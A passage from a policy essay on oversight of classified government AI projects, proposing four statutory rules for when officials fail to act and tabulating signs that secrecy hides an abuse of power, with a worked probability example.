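An overseer who wins access after a long delay may be examining a model that nobody uses any more. An investigation that took as long as the Senate's and ended in December 2026 would have begun in March 2021, 20 months before the release of ChatGPT. Even the eight-month delay to the complaint about Gabbard is long for AI, since Anthropic released three successors to Mythos Preview within about seven months of announcing it.

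Congress can set rules in advance for what happens when officials do nothing, although it can't make courts and negotiations keep up with this. Four such rules seem promising, but each needs some care.

A deadline achieves little without a consequence for missing it, as the 2019 complaint that reached Congress late shows. If an agency head doesn't give a whistleblower security directions within seven days, the law could have the committee's own security staff provide them. With the 21 days the law already allows, even a disputed complaint would reach Congress in about four weeks. Some of these complaints would be mistaken, but they would do little harm, since only a few people with security clearances would read them.

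**Automatic notice to a second body.** A rule could require an inspector general to tell both parties' leaders on the intelligence committees about every urgent complaint on the day it arrives, giving only its date and the agency concerned. For AI, a change to whom a model obeys could also trigger a notice to a court. This is probably the least burdensome of the four rules and the hardest to abuse. It works only if the second body is independent of the first, so two offices that answer to the president would not be enough.

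**Secrecy that expires.** Restrictions on who may know about a project could lapse after, say, 90 days unless someone outside the agency renews them. They should lapse in stages, with the full committee and its cleared staff gaining access first, so that a real secret doesn't become public because someone forgot to renew them. Expiry dates can work. The NSA shut down its bulk collection of Americans' phone records on May 31, 2015, hours before the law authorizing it expired, although Congress soon let it resume for six months. But that program was already public, and officials running a secret one might continue past the deadline.

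**Suspension of unreported projects.** The law already forbids spending on some secret programs until Congress has heard about them. Congress could also require a data center or developer to stop serving a classified system unless it has a numbered receipt showing that a committee knows about the system. The receipt would not need to reveal what the system does. This would be the most forceful option, because it does not rely on the officials who hid the project, but also the riskiest. Switching off a military system could get soldiers killed, and a supplier could misuse its power to do so. The rule would need a statute because it would conflict with the June 2026 memorandum's ban on vendors disabling government AI. A safer version would leave the system running but block new users and changes to its instructions until the receipt arrived.

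A president determined to break the law could defy all four rules. The rules would still help, because an engineer ordered to keep an unreported system running would know that the order was illegal. Today, that engineer may have to wait years for a court to rule it illegal.

### Signs that secrecy has become cover

An overseer rarely gets proof at the start. The signs below justify asking more questions, and all of them can have innocent explanations.

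| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Officials cut access soon after someone objects | They discovered a leak | Check whether they suspected the leak before the objection |
| A person who complained loses their clearance | A routine check found a real problem | Compare how the agency treated others with the same problem |
| Nobody will put a refusal in writing | Lawyers are still working on it | Set a date and ask again |
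| Only one lawyer has approved the project | It was urgent | Ask for a second lawyer now that there is time |
| A project changes its name or office just before a report is due | An ordinary reorganization | Look for plans that predate the deadline |
| Logs are missing or kept only briefly | Privacy rules or storage costs | See whether similar projects keep theirs longer |
| Leaders exempt themselves from limits on a model | They are testing it | Ask for the test plan and results |
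| Secrecy continues after its stated reason has gone | Nobody remembered to review it | Ask for a review and see who resists |
| Officials brief their political allies but not the opposition | The allies sit on the relevant committee | Check whether the opposition's members of that committee also got a briefing |

One sign of abuse is not enough to justify an accusation. Suppose one secret project in 100 is cover for an abuse of power, and a particular sign appears in 80% of those projects and 20% of honest ones. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would lead to the same conclusion. Seeing the sign raises the chance of abuse from 1% to only about 4%, because there are so many more honest projects. Three signs that are equally telling and independent of one another raise it to 39%, and four raise it to 72%.

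The signs often have a common cause. A nervous security chief protecting a genuine secret might restrict access, refuse to write anything down and delete logs quickly. An overseer should therefore worry more about two signs from different places, such as missing logs at a developer and a late notice from the Pentagon, than about four from the same office.
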